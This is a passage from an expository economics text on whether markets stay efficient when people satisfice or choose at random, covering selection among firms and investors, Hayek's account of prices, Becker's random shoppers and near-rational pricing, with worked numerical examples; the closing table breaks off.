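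The paper proves that nearly all games with many players have a satisficing equilibrium in which one person plays a second-best response and everybody else plays a best one. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. By comparison, only about 63% of games have a pure Nash equilibrium. The paper also shows that people can reach a satisficing equilibrium without any planning. In nearly all large games, play settles down if everyone occasionally switches to one of their best few responses (at least the best two).

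The result for "nearly all games" gives equal weight to every possible combination of preferences, but real markets are not random draws from those combinations. To address this, Pradelski and Tarbush also prove that satisficing equilibria exist whenever people's interests are nearly aligned. In their example, firms choose production processes and prefer inputs that few others use. If each firm also slightly prefers to use the same process as a particular competitor, a pure Nash equilibrium may not exist, but a satisficing equilibrium does.

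These theorems are about stability, and a stable outcome may be good or bad for the people in it. In another of the paper's games, two brothers each name a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each boy gets double his number of dreidels. If they differ, each gets his own number, and the boy who named the smaller one gets 12 more. When both name 10, each gets 20, for the largest possible total, 40. If his brother names 10, an optimiser would name 9 and get 21, leaving his brother with 10. Two boys who are content with a second-best response can both stay at 10, so here satisficing can lead to a better result than optimising would. But when everyone has only two options, every outcome is a satisficing equilibrium, including the worst, because each option is at least second best.

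A second-best response may also be far from optimal, because the definition depends only on how responses rank, not on how much their payoffs differ. In the shekel game, two players who both ask for 20 get 20 each, although either could have got 39 by asking for 19.

### What Simon concluded about markets

Simon did not think that bounded rationality makes markets fail. In his Nobel lecture he accepted that the standard theory, with suitable changes, might work for economies that are fairly stable and close to competitive equilibrium. He thought the theory did badly when people face real uncertainty or when a few large firms have to guess one another's moves.

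He also denied that market data show that people optimise. For instance, top executives' pay rises regularly with company size. Simon explained this with a custom that fixes the ratio between managers' salaries and those of their immediate subordinates. Larger companies have more layers of management, so the ratio applies more times. Economists who derived the same pattern from profit maximisation had to add special assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed.

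Milton Friedman had argued that unrealistic assumptions do not matter if the predictions are good enough. Simon replied that predictions about markets change when economists change their assumptions about how people decide. In many of the models he surveyed, firms have slack, meaning that they run well below their best performance. Such a firm can absorb a rise in costs by cutting waste, so an economist who knows only the costs and prices cannot predict its response. Simon recommended redoing each analysis with different assumptions about decision-making and trusting only the conclusions that hold under all of them. He compared the standard theory to the law of falling bodies in a vacuum, which is no use for predicting how a heavy object sinks in molasses.

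Simon later argued that economists overrate how much markets do. In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), he held that "organizational economies" is a better name for modern industrial societies than "market economies". Collins, in *The importance of firms*, quotes a passage in which a visitor from space sees firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of what the visitor sees is green, whether it approaches the United States or the Soviet Union. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon estimated that roughly 80% of American economic activity takes place inside organisations.

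If that is right, the welfare theorem's premise that firms maximise profit matters at least as much as its premise about consumers. Managers direct most of the work inside a firm and prices play little part, so gains from better organisation depend on somebody looking for them. Most of the theories of the firm that Simon reviewed replace maximum profit with a target. A firm that meets its target and does nothing about its waste uses more labour and materials than it needs, and consumers cannot undo that loss by trading with each other, however well they choose. How long such a firm lasts depends partly on whether its competitors waste less. The economist Sidney Winter built models of competition among satisficing firms.

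## The view that selection makes survivors behave as if they optimised

A wasteful firm can survive while its competitors are equally wasteful. Once one of them cuts its costs and its price, the others have to follow or lose their customers. Some economists conclude that the surviving firms look as if they had optimised, even though their managers cannot, because competition removes the firms that choose badly.

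### Alchian's travellers

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a manager cannot follow the instruction "maximise profit" when the future is uncertain, because each decision leads to a range of possible profits. One project may have a higher average profit than another but also a larger chance of a big loss, and the instruction does not settle which to choose. But firms that turn out to make positive profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

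In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, by luck, though they may look wise. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, although nobody has changed direction. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing how anyone chose a road.

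The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that they employ as many people as before. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive. So the average surviving firm uses less labour per machine, as the textbook predicts. Alchian concluded that surveys of managers cannot refute textbook predictions about whole industries.

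Alchian claimed much less for the survivors. A race has a winner "even if all the competitors loaf", and a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and each pair tosses a coin once a second for eight hours a day, stopping when the two players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years about a dozen, if heirs took over from the players. So a firm's survival for a hundred years is weak evidence of good management unless we know how many firms started.

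Alchian thought that managers copy successful firms' practices, including their usual markups and accounting ratios, rather than acting at random. A faulty copy sometimes turns out to be an improvement. But he doubted that trial and error leads to the best option. A nearsighted grasshopper on a pile of rocks can climb to the top of the rock it is on, but it may have to go down before it can reach the top of the pile. John had the same problem, since he could not have reached his car by small improvements to his budget.

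### Friedman's billiard player

Milton Friedman drew the stronger conclusion in 1953 that firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and maximised their expected returns. He compared them to expert billiard players, whose shots an observer could predict very well by assuming that they solved equations before each one. The players do not solve equations, but they would not be experts if they could not get nearly the same result. Managers, likewise, may act out of habit or at random. In Friedman's account, a firm prospers and expands when its managers' behaviour happens to be what maximisation requires, and otherwise shrinks unless somebody puts in money from outside.

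The analogy is weaker than Friedman needed, because a player becomes known as an expert by beating other players. The best player in a weak club may regularly miss shots that a calculation would find, and predictions based on perfect play would then be wrong. The economist Stephen Enke, whom Blume and Easley (2007) quote in *Market Competition and Selection*, argued in 1951 that active competition removes such shortcomings among firms in the long run, because only firms that have optimised "almost or completely" can still earn enough to survive. That holds if some firms are already close to the optimum, but if none are, competition will not force the price down very far.

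Friedman also cited as evidence the countless times economists had applied the maximising hypothesis without the results contradicting it. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), Sidney Winter objected that theories without maximisation predict many of the same results, so those successes do not favour either side. Alchian's prediction about wages is one example.

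To get from survival to an efficient economy, the selection argument needs five premises:

1. Some firms already behave in nearly the best way.
2. Firms that behave well go on behaving well.
3. Profitable firms grow and unprofitable firms shrink.
4. Selection works faster than the conditions that determine profit change.
5. The behaviour that selection favours is the behaviour that efficiency requires.

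In his doctoral thesis, finished in 1964, Winter tested Friedman's claim with simple models of an evolving industry. He found that the claim depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

### What firms try and what they keep

Competition can only select from what firms do. Alchian thought that variety might be enough, since with enough people betting at random on eight horse races, somebody will pick all eight winners. But a firm that makes thirty independent yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion possible combinations, and a thousand firms choosing at random would try fewer than one in a million of them. The best of those thousand would almost certainly rank in the top 1% of all combinations. Whether it would earn nearly as much as the best possible combination depends on how profits vary across combinations.

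Selection also works only if firms that choose well keep doing so. Friedman allowed for managers who act at random, but selection achieves nothing if they make a fresh random choice every year. Suppose half of all firms choose well each year by luck. Those firms grow, but only half of them will choose well the next year, the same share as among the rest, so the industry never improves.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Winter describe a firm as having certain capabilities and decision rules at any given time, which it keeps using until it searches for better ones. These stable habits make selection possible, but they also make firms slow to respond when conditions change. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) describe the book as applying Darwin's variation, replication and selection to firms.

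### How contented firms can reach the competitive price

Simon's satisficers keep a method that is good enough and search for another only when it disappoints them. Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, proved that an industry of satisficing firms can still reach the competitive outcome under certain conditions.

Suppose that firms can make a product by methods that cost 10, 8 or 6 per unit, and that every firm looks for another method only when it is losing money. At first they all use the most expensive method and the price is 10. Nobody makes a loss, so nobody searches. Then a newcomer tries the method that costs 6, earns 4 on every unit and expands. The extra output pushes the price down to 9. The older firms now lose money, and some of them find the method that costs 8 and stop searching. As the newcomer keeps growing, the price falls below 8 and they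 search again. The process ends when the price is 6 and every remaining firm uses the cheapest method. A textbook model of profit-maximising firms predicts the same result, although these firms looked for a better method only when they were losing money.

Without the newcomer, the price in the example would have stayed at 10 forever, so selection works only if some firms keep trying new methods while the rest are content. The firms that search are the "innovating remnant" in Winter's title. They must have a reasonable chance of finding the best method, which is plausible with three methods but not with a billion. The newcomer must also want to grow. If it had been content to earn 4 per unit on a small output, the price would hardly have moved.

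Blume and Easley point out that Nelson and Winter's model, in which firms end up behaving as if they maximised profit, has fixed prices and gives all firms access to the same technology. So one way of running a firm is the most profitable whatever the other firms do.

### Why profitable firms may not grow

A firm that maximises profit for its owners may be less likely to survive than one that does not. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) studied firms with random earnings whose owners decide how much to take out as dividends. Owners who maximise the expected discounted value of their dividends never leave more than a certain amount in the firm. Eventually a run of losses uses up that amount and the firm fails.

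For example, suppose a firm gains 1 in 60% of years and loses 1 in the rest. It begins with a reserve of 10 and pays out anything above that. Ten losses in a row will bankrupt it. The chance of this in any particular decade is only about one in 9,500, but it is certain to happen eventually. A firm that starts with 10 and never pays out anything has a 98% chance of surviving forever. Dutta and Radner concluded that, if new firms are varied enough, practically none of the firms that survive for a very long time will have maximised profit.

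Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modelled firms that can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. If all owners are equally patient, a firm that consistently earns a higher return eventually drives out one that earns less. But a patient owner who runs a firm badly may outgrow a better manager who reinvests a smaller share of earnings. Selection also fails to remove a firm that is the only producer of something people need, because the price of its product rises as the firm shrinks.

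Even where selection works, it may be slow. A firm that grows 2% a year faster than its competitor needs 35 years to double its relative size. Technology and tastes can change several times in that period, so a firm that was well adapted at the start may be badly adapted by the end.

### Maximising firms in an inefficient economy

Blume and Easley also found that an economy in which only profit-maximising firms survive can be permanently inefficient. In one of their examples, four firms turn the same input (call it clay) into two goods (call them cups and saucers).

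| Firm | Cups per unit of clay | Saucers per unit of clay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Firms 3 and 4 are wasteful. If firm 1 uses 90% of a unit of clay and firm 2 uses the rest, they make 0.905 cups and 0.19 saucers, more of both than firm 3 makes from the same clay. Splitting the clay 30–70 between firms 1 and 2 likewise yields more of both than firm 4 makes. In competitive equilibrium, only firms 1 and 2 operate.

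But firms in this economy have to pay for their clay out of earlier sales. If firm 1 has too much money, it makes too many cups, their price collapses and it loses money. The economy then produces too many saucers, and their price collapses too. If people are fairly willing to use one good in place of the other, these swings die down and the economy reaches the competitive equilibrium. If they want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, the swings continue indefinitely, and in the most extreme cases only the two wasteful firms survive.

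This happens because each firm's money is multiplied by its return in every period. Suppose that only the scarcer good is worth anything, and that cups are scarce in one period and saucers in the next. Over the two periods, firm 1's money grows in proportion to 1 × 0.1, or 0.1. The figure is 0.05 for firm 2, but 0.135 and 0.21 for the wasteful firms, because they make a more balanced mix. An entrepreneur who discovers firm 1's method when firms 3 and 4 already dominate will lose everything, even with a third of the industry's money at the start.

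This example undermines two of the premises. Conditions change during selection, because growing and shrinking firms alter the prices that determine which firms are profitable. Selection here also favours steady returns rather than the low waste that efficiency requires. It can favour inefficient firms in other ways too, for instance when a firm grows by exploiting its customers' mistakes.

Investors who foresaw the swings would solve the problem by moving money between firms 1 and 2 at the right times. But if all investors had such foresight, they would never fund a wasteful firm, and selection would have none to remove. If investors disagree, those with mistaken expectations may keep wasteful firms in business. Whether selection works among firms then depends on whether it works among investors.

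### Investors who bet on a coin

A simplified version of a model in Blume and Easley (2006), *The Market Organism*, illustrates how selection works among investors. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, and before each toss people can buy tickets that pay $1 for heads and tickets that pay $1 for tails. Each investor reinvests the same fraction of their wealth every time and divides that money between the two tickets according to their beliefs. Someone who thinks heads has a 60% chance spends 60% of it on heads. The price of each ticket is then the average of the investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

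Suppose one investor believes 60% and another believes 50%. Whenever the coin lands heads, the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Whenever it lands tails, the ratio falls by a factor of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 per toss.

Since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, it takes roughly 340 tosses on average for the first investor to become a thousand times richer than the second. After 100 tosses, the investor with the wrong belief still has an 18% chance of being ahead through luck.

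| Beliefs about heads | Who wins | Average gain per toss in log wealth | Tosses for a thousandfold lead | Price of heads in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 60% | 0.020 | 340 | $0.60 |
| 55% and 50% | 55% | 0.015 | 460 | $0.55 |
| 60% and 55% | 60% | 0.005 | 1,360 | $0.60 |
| 50% and 70% | 50% | 0.002 | 2,800 | $0.50 |

In the second row, the investor who believes 55% ends up with nearly all the wealth, and the price settles at the wrong level. Selection favours the best belief that any investor holds, as Alchian's race would suggest.

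The last row shows a worse case. If the two investors start with equal wealth, the price is exactly right at first because their errors cancel, but it gets less accurate as the investor who believes 50% slowly wins. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* notes that selecting the single most accurate investor destroys the advantage of averaging many people's errors, for which markets are sometimes praised.

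### When the best-informed investor wins

Alvaro Sandroni (2000) proved a much more general version of this result, and *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley 2006) extended it. Suppose that people can bet on every possible event (markets are complete), total resources do not grow without limit, and everyone is equally patient. If some investors have correct beliefs, then in the long run everyone whose beliefs stay wrong loses everything, whatever the investors' attitudes to risk. Investors buy claims that pay out in events they consider likely and sell claims that pay out in events they consider unlikely, so those with the most accurate beliefs end up holding the claims that pay out.

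Survival also depends on patience. Blume and Easley give each investor a survival index, which in the coin example is the logarithm of the fraction reinvested minus the average log wealth lost per toss through wrong beliefs. Only investors with the highest index survive. Suppose the investor who believes 60% reinvests 95% of their wealth each time and the one who believes 50% reinvests 98%. Saving more raises the second investor's index by 0.031 and the wrong belief lowers it by 0.020, so only the second investor survives and the price of heads settles at $0.50.

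These theorems support the as-if view less than they may seem to. Everyone in them already maximises expected utility, meaning the average satisfaction they expect given their own beliefs, so selection only decides whose beliefs prevail. When investors follow arbitrary rules instead, the winner is someone who saves at least as much as anyone else and divides the money according to the true odds, which a person could do out of habit. Blume and Easley report that some optimising investors do not follow this rule because their attitude to risk leads them to choose differently, and that they may lose to people whose rules no optimiser would choose.

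Survival does not measure welfare either. An investor who disappears under the theorem's conditions chose that risk and thought it worth taking. The result is Pareto efficient by the standard definition, even if several people bet their future income on beliefs that could not all have been right. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a different welfare criterion for people with conflicting beliefs, under which restrictions on trading are sometimes desirable.

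### When nobody can bet against a mistake

Selection can favour an investor with wrong beliefs if markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, describe two investors who can save only by buying one asset. The asset always doubles their money, but one investor expects their money to triple and so saves more. If the two are equally rich at some date, the investor with correct beliefs holds 40% of their combined wealth one period later and about 2.5% after nine periods.

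At a true return of 2, the correct investor is following the best plan by consuming more and saving less than the optimist. But the correct investor can't profit from the optimist's mistake, because nobody sells a claim that pays out when the asset only doubles. Blume and Easley explain that in a fuller version of the example, adding such a claim would complete the market and the optimist would eventually lose everything. Real markets are incomplete in many ways, and people who spot a mistake may also lack the money to bet against it.

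Long-run survival depends on average growth in log wealth, so a higher average return doesn't ensure it. This weakens the related argument that mistaken investors survive because they take more risk and so earn more on average. For example, if a heads ticket costs $0.50, someone who always puts everything on heads earns 20% per toss on average, more than anyone who also buys tails tickets, but loses everything the first time the coin lands tails.

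Leonid Kogan and co-authors showed in 2006 that mistaken investors can have a large effect on prices even when their share of total wealth has become negligible. A small sum can buy a claim to a large payoff in a very unlikely event, such as an extreme boom, and the price of a share depends partly on what investors will pay for its returns in such events. Friedman's followers had usually assumed that investors who lose their money also stop affecting prices.

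## The view that prices and constraints do the work

Selection takes time, and it can favour the wrong firms and investors. Some economists think a market can work well whoever takes part, because prices, budgets and trading rules limit the mistakes people can make. Friedrich Hayek argued that prices make each person's decision much simpler. Gary Becker argued that limited budgets make market demand orderly even if consumers choose at random.

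### What a price saves its users

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against central planning. He objected to economists' usual description of society's problem as finding the best use of known resources for known ends, because nobody ever has all this knowledge. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics leave it out because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. The people on the spot therefore have to make the decisions, and they need some way of learning what matters elsewhere.

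In Hayek's example, somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. The users of tin do not need to know which happened, because a higher price is enough to make them use less. Some turn to substitutes, which become scarcer, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes, although hardly anybody knows what caused it.

In an invented example, two factories each use 10 grams of tin to seal a can. Glue would do the same job for 25 cents in the first factory and 40 cents in the second. At 2 cents a gram, tin costs 20 cents a can, so both factories use it. At 3 cents a gram, it costs 30 cents a can, so the first factory switches to glue and the second does not. The higher price frees tin where it is cheapest to replace, although nobody compared the two factories.

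The price spreads information, since the first manager acts on the shortage without hearing about it. Hayek argued separately that prices also save computation. He imagined a single mind that knew everything about a small economy. Even this mind would not reconsider every use of every resource after each small change. It would give each resource a number reflecting its importance in all its uses, then adjust quantities one at a time by comparing the numbers. So prices would be useful even if nobody lacked information.

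Prices can greatly reduce the number of options anyone has to compare. There are more than a million ways to divide twenty factories between tin and glue, but given a price, each of the twenty managers compares only two costs. Instead of listing every combination, a sensible planner would rank the factories by the cost of glue and switch the cheapest ones first, but the cost at which she stopped would serve as a price.

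Each person still has to solve their own problem, and knowing every price does not make that easy for a consumer choosing among indivisible goods. Hayek's argument is therefore more convincing for a manager choosing between tin and glue than for a household planning its whole budget.

Hayek thought it remarkable enough that tens of thousands of people "move in the right direction" without orders, even if they adjust imperfectly. He conceded that the system works less well as prices become more rigid. The people in his account are also active. Managers struggle constantly to keep costs down, and traders make a living from price differences. If the first manager ignored the price and kept using tin, the price would have to rise above 4 cents before the second factory freed any, and society would spend 40 cents on glue instead of 25.

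### Becker's random shoppers

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Becker tried to show that people buy less of a good when its price rises even if they do not choose rationally.

Suppose a shopper has 100 to spend on coffee and rice, which both cost 1 per kilo. She spends it all but divides it at random, with every division equally likely. She may buy anything from 0 to 100 kilos of coffee, and on average she buys 50. If the price of coffee doubles, she can buy at most 50 kilos, and the average falls to 25. Peck (2006) gives the general formula: a shopper who spends an average share α of her income I on a good with price p buys αI/p units on average. In Becker's case α is one half. The formula holds for any other distribution of shares, provided that the average share does not change with the price.

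Individual shoppers remain unpredictable, and about a quarter of them happen to buy more coffee when the price doubles. But the average purchase of 1,000 shoppers at a price of 1 will be between 48 and 52 kilos about 97% of the time.

Shoppers buy less partly because the price rise makes them poorer. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) explains that Becker removed this effect by raising their income until they could again afford the old average purchase. In the example, income has to rise to 150, and shoppers who choose at random then buy 37.5 kilos of coffee on average.

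Becker also considered inert consumers, who buy what they bought before if they can. Someone who used to buy 30 kilos of coffee and 70 of rice can still do so on a budget of 150, but someone who bought 80 of coffee and 20 of rice would now need 180 and has to buy something else. The table assumes that inert consumers' original purchases were spread evenly along the budget line and that they cut back only on coffee, by as little as possible. The optimisers in the last column score a bundle by multiplying the two amounts, as Nina and Omar did.

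| Price of coffee | Income | Random shoppers (average kilos) | Inert shoppers (average kilos) | Optimisers (kilos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 150 | 37.5 | 43.75 | 37.5 |

Budgets seem to limit even smokers' consumption. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, connects Becker's paper with a study called *So You Want to Quit Smoking: Have You Tried a Mobile Phone?* The study followed 2,100 households in the Philippines between 2003 and 2006 and found that owning a mobile phone reduced monthly tobacco consumption by 20%, apparently because people paid for calls with money they would have spent on tobacco. An optimiser might have done the same, so the study shows that budgets matter but not how people choose.

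According to *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), Becker denied that firms have budget constraints but held that no firm can lose money forever. Suppose 1,000 firms each make one unit by a method picked at random, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 10. About 400 can stay in business at a price of 4, and about 600 at a price of 6. Supply rises with the price even though no firm has tried to maximise profit. The argument is close to Alchian's and has the same weakness, since wasteful firms can survive too.

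### Orderly demand without efficiency

Random shoppers can produce the same market totals as optimisers and still lose much of the benefit they could get from the goods they buy. When both prices are 1, for example, one shopper might buy 80 kilos of coffee and 20 of rice, and another 20 of coffee and 80 of rice. If both have tastes like Nina's, each scores 1,600. The first would give up only a quarter of a kilo of rice for another kilo of coffee, while the second would give up 4. If they swapped 30 kilos of coffee for 30 of rice, each would have 50 of both and score 2,500.

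Together the two shoppers bought 100 kilos of each good, the same amounts two optimisers would have bought. Someone who saw only prices and total sales could not tell that the two shoppers had left gains from trade unrealised. On average, a random shopper with these tastes ends up as well off as an optimiser who has only about 79 to spend, a loss equal to about a fifth of her income.

This also undermines a common way of measuring welfare. Economists usually treat the demand curve as a record of what people are willing to pay. If sales per person fall from 50 to 25 as the price rises from 1 to 2, they infer that people valued the lost 25 units at between 1 and 2 each. But Becker's shoppers would have bought the same amounts even if they hated coffee. *Of Microfoundations* concludes that Becker, who meant to defend standard economics, had cut the link between market data and people's welfare.

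Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer similarly conclude that without rational consumers, economists can keep their predictions about market order but must give up the claim that markets are optimal. They are right that the usual proof no longer applies. The outcome could still be efficient if the two shoppers kept trading until nothing was left to gain, but they would then have to know what they like, which Becker's argument does not require.

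### Who changes the prices?

The Austrian school economist Israel Kirzner replied to Becker later in 1962. He accepted that random or inert consumers might respond to a price change as Becker described, but objected that Becker had not explained why prices change. In Kirzner's view, prices move towards equilibrium because people whose plans fail make better ones. As Langlois puts the objection, Becker's consumers take prices as given, so somebody else has to set them, presumably firms that notice changes and respond rationally.

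Suppose a shop has 40,000 kilos of coffee for 1,000 shoppers who choose at random. At a price of 1 they want about 50,000 kilos, so the shop runs out. Supply equals demand at a price of 1.25, but nothing in the shoppers' behaviour moves the price there. A shopkeeper who set prices at random would find it only by luck.

Becker published a short reply in 1963. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer report that it does not address how prices come about, and they suspect he had assumed, without saying so, the textbook's imaginary coordinator who raises and lowers prices. His central claim was still that limited opportunities force even irrational people to adjust. He reprinted the original paper in 1976 without mentioning the exchange.

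Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer offer a better answer on his behalf. In laboratory double auctions, computer programs that bid at random under a no-loss rule produce prices close to equilibrium. Trading rules may therefore bring about the price adjustment that Kirzner attributed to purposeful people.

Kirzner's objection also requires less rationality than it may seem to. Suppose the shopkeeper raises the price by 5% whenever the coffee runs out and lowers it by 5% whenever some is left over. After five shortages the price is 1.28, and from then on it stays within a few cents of 1.25. The shopkeeper has a purpose and responds to failure, but has not optimised anything. Peter Boettke and Frédéric Sautet, introducing a later edition of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960), summarise him as arguing that people who pursue objectives are already rational. Markets do need people who are rational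 in that sense, but the first welfare theorem requires much more of them.

### When the situation leaves little choice

The philosophers Debra Satz and John Ferejohn gave a more general version of the argument in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994). They thought that rational-choice explanations often work better as claims about people's situations than as claims about psychology, in which people's beliefs and desires cause them to pick the best option. Most philosophers had read such explanations as psychological claims. According to Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016), they held that the theory is most credible "where human choice is severely constrained".

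For example, the theory predicts the behaviour of political parties much better than the behaviour of individual voters. A voter can choose on a whim and suffer nothing for it, but a party that keeps ignoring what wins elections loses its place to another. Peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risks for a similar reason. The same pattern would appear if other individuals were in such positions, so an observer can infer their interests from their positions. Satz and Ferejohn did not deny that people have beliefs and desires, and they required a structural explanation to fit at least one plausible account of what the individuals do.

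This differs from Becker's argument, in which individual shoppers are erratic and only their average behaviour is regular. Satz and Ferejohn were concerned with situations that leave each individual little choice, like that of the graduate student on $25,000 a year.

If competition forces firms to cut costs, accurate predictions about firms are weak evidence that managers calculate well, and even weaker evidence that consumers do. If so, the standard theory should also predict less accurately where competition is weaker, as it is for a monopolist with secure profits.

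Vernon Smith, who won a Nobel prize for his laboratory experiments on markets, argued that a market's rationality lies in its rules and customs. He distinguished constructivist rationality, found in plans and rules that people work out by deliberate reasoning, from ecological rationality, found in undesigned orders that grow out of norms, traditions and habits. Dekker and Remic (2018), in *Two types of ecological rationality*, warn that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses the second term differently. Smith means a property of the whole system, whereas Gigerenzer calls a person ecologically rational if they use a simple rule suited to the environment, such as predicting that the tennis player whose name comes to mind first will win Wimbledon.

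In his first classroom experiment, Smith gave each buyer a maximum price and each seller a minimum price, then let them walk around and bargain freely. He tested whether prices converged to the equilibrium that standard theory predicts, and later varied the rules and limited the traders' information to see when they still did. Dekker and Remic explain that he called such outcomes rational because prices converged, without supposing that every trader had chosen rationally. He therefore judged success by the textbook standard, and his laboratory markets also fit the distinction imperfectly because he designed their rules himself.

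### Evidence that would count against the view

Falling demand at higher prices cannot show whether consumers optimise, since random shoppers and optimisers both produce it. But their individual choices differ. Suppose an experimenter gives a shopper a budget of 100 when coffee and rice both cost 1 per kilo, and later a budget of 150 when coffee costs 2 and rice still costs 1. She first picks 30 kilos of coffee and 70 of rice, then 60 of coffee and 30 of rice. Each time, the bundle she rejected would have cost less than the one she chose, so her choices contradict each other. An optimiser with stable tastes who always wants more would never choose this way, but a random shopper would one time in six. Moscati and Tubaro discuss six experiments that test optimising against random choice in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*.

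If people turn out to be more consistent than random shoppers, that refutes random choice as a description of them, but not the view that market outcomes come mainly from prices and constraints. Becker argued that market demand would be much the same either way. Keeping the budgets and trading rules fixed while changing the people tests this view directly. If replacing skilled traders with careless ones greatly reduces the surplus, the rules alone did not produce it in that market. Changing the rules while keeping the same people, as Smith did, tests whether the rules affect the outcome. To measure the surplus, the experimenter has to know what each trader's goods are worth to them, since Becker's shoppers show that prices and total sales can look normal while much of the surplus is missing.

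Satz and Ferejohn's version would also fail if the standard theory predicted the choices of voters, monopolists and rich shoppers as accurately as those of parties, competitive firms and poor peasants, because tight constraints would then not explain the theory's success. Defenders of the view also have to name the constraints that matter before they see the results. Otherwise they could attribute any failure to a missing rule and any success to an unnoticed one.

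## The view that near-optimal choice is close enough

Participants in Murawski and Bossaerts's knapsack experiment usually failed to find the most valuable set of items, but the sets they submitted were worth nearly as much. Many economists would consider that close enough. If people generally choose this well, the first welfare theorem should hold approximately in markets of ordinary people.

The mathematics of optimisation gives good reason to expect small mistakes to do little harm to the people who make them, but much less reason to expect the same for everyone else.

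### Why a small mistake costs little

Suppose demand in a market follows p = 10 − q and supply follows p = q, where p is the price and q the quantity. Buyers value the last of q units at 10 − q and sellers spend q to make it, so it adds 10 − 2q to the surplus. Adding up all the units gives a total surplus of 10q − q², which reaches its maximum of 25 when q is 5.

If the market trades half a unit too little, the quantity is 10% too low, but the surplus falls by only 0.25, or 1%, to 24.75. In this market, an error of size e always reduces the surplus by e².

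| Quantity traded | Error in quantity | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 4.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 20% | 4% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 25% |

Small errors do little harm because the trades at stake are barely worth making. When the quantity is 4.9, buyers value one more unit at 5.10 and sellers can make it for 4.90, so hardly any gain is left. More generally, when a payoff changes smoothly and the best choice lies between the extremes, the payoff curve is flat at its top, so a slightly wrong choice loses almost nothing. Economists call this an envelope argument.

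The argument does not cover payoffs that jump, as they do in all-or-nothing choices like John's car. Someone who misses a train by one minute loses as much as someone who misses it by ten.

Flat payoffs also make the theory's predictions less precise. An economist who knows only that the market loses at most 1% of the surplus can conclude that the quantity is between 4.5 and 5.5. If the permitted loss is 4%, the range is 4 to 6. So people can do nearly as well as optimisers while behaving noticeably differently from them.

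### When the market has already left its peak

Suppose the government taxes the good at 2 a unit. Buyers pay 6, sellers keep 4, and the quantity falls to 4. Counting the tax revenue, the surplus is 24. If the market then trades half a unit too little, the quantity is 3.5 and the surplus is 22.75. The same error reduces the surplus by 0.25 without the tax but by 1.25 with it, or 5% of the maximum. A monopolist who restricted sales to 4 would have the same effect as the tax.

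In the market with the tax, the surplus still rises with the quantity traded. Buyers value one more unit at 6 and it costs only 4 to make, so even a small shortfall in trade loses about 2 per unit. An error in the other direction would help, since trading 4.5 units would raise the surplus to 24.75.

The person who makes the mistake may hardly notice it. In a market with 1,000 identical buyers, each has the demand curve p = 10 − q, and sellers supply q units per buyer at a price of q. With a tax of 2 per unit, buyers pay 6 and the best choice for each is 4 units. One buyer takes only 3.5. The missing half unit was worth slightly more to her than its price, so she loses 0.125, while the government loses 1 in tax. The total loss is nine times her own, but she has little reason to correct the mistake.

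Most real economies tax wages and sales, and many firms can set their own prices. As a result, people's small mistakes can often have a large effect on others.

### Firms that leave their prices alone

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen built a theory of recessions on this gap between private and social losses. In two 1985 papers, including *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle, with Wage and Price Inertia*, they called behaviour near-rational if it is not the best available but loses the person or firm very little. They wanted to explain why a change in the money supply affects output and jobs. If every firm optimised, 5% more money would raise all prices and wages by 5% and change nothing else.

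In Akerlof and Yellen's model, each firm sells its own variety of a product and sets its own price. Firms also pay more than they have to, because better-paid workers put in more effort, so some people who would work at the going wage cannot find jobs. When the money supply changes, some firms keep their old prices and wages for a while and the rest adjust optimally. Akerlof and Yellen showed that the loss to the firms that do not adjust grows with the square of the change, while the effect on employment grows in proportion to it. If the change is small enough, the loss is negligible compared with the effect on employment.

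A simplified version fixes the real wage, so firms choose only their prices. A firm that charges p when the average price is P and the money supply is M sells (p/P)<sup>−5</sup> × M/P units. It needs 1% more labour to produce 0.75% more. Suppose the money supply rises by 5%.

| Firms that keep their old price | Rise in employment | Profit that each of these firms gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A single firm | none | 3.8% |
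| 10% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
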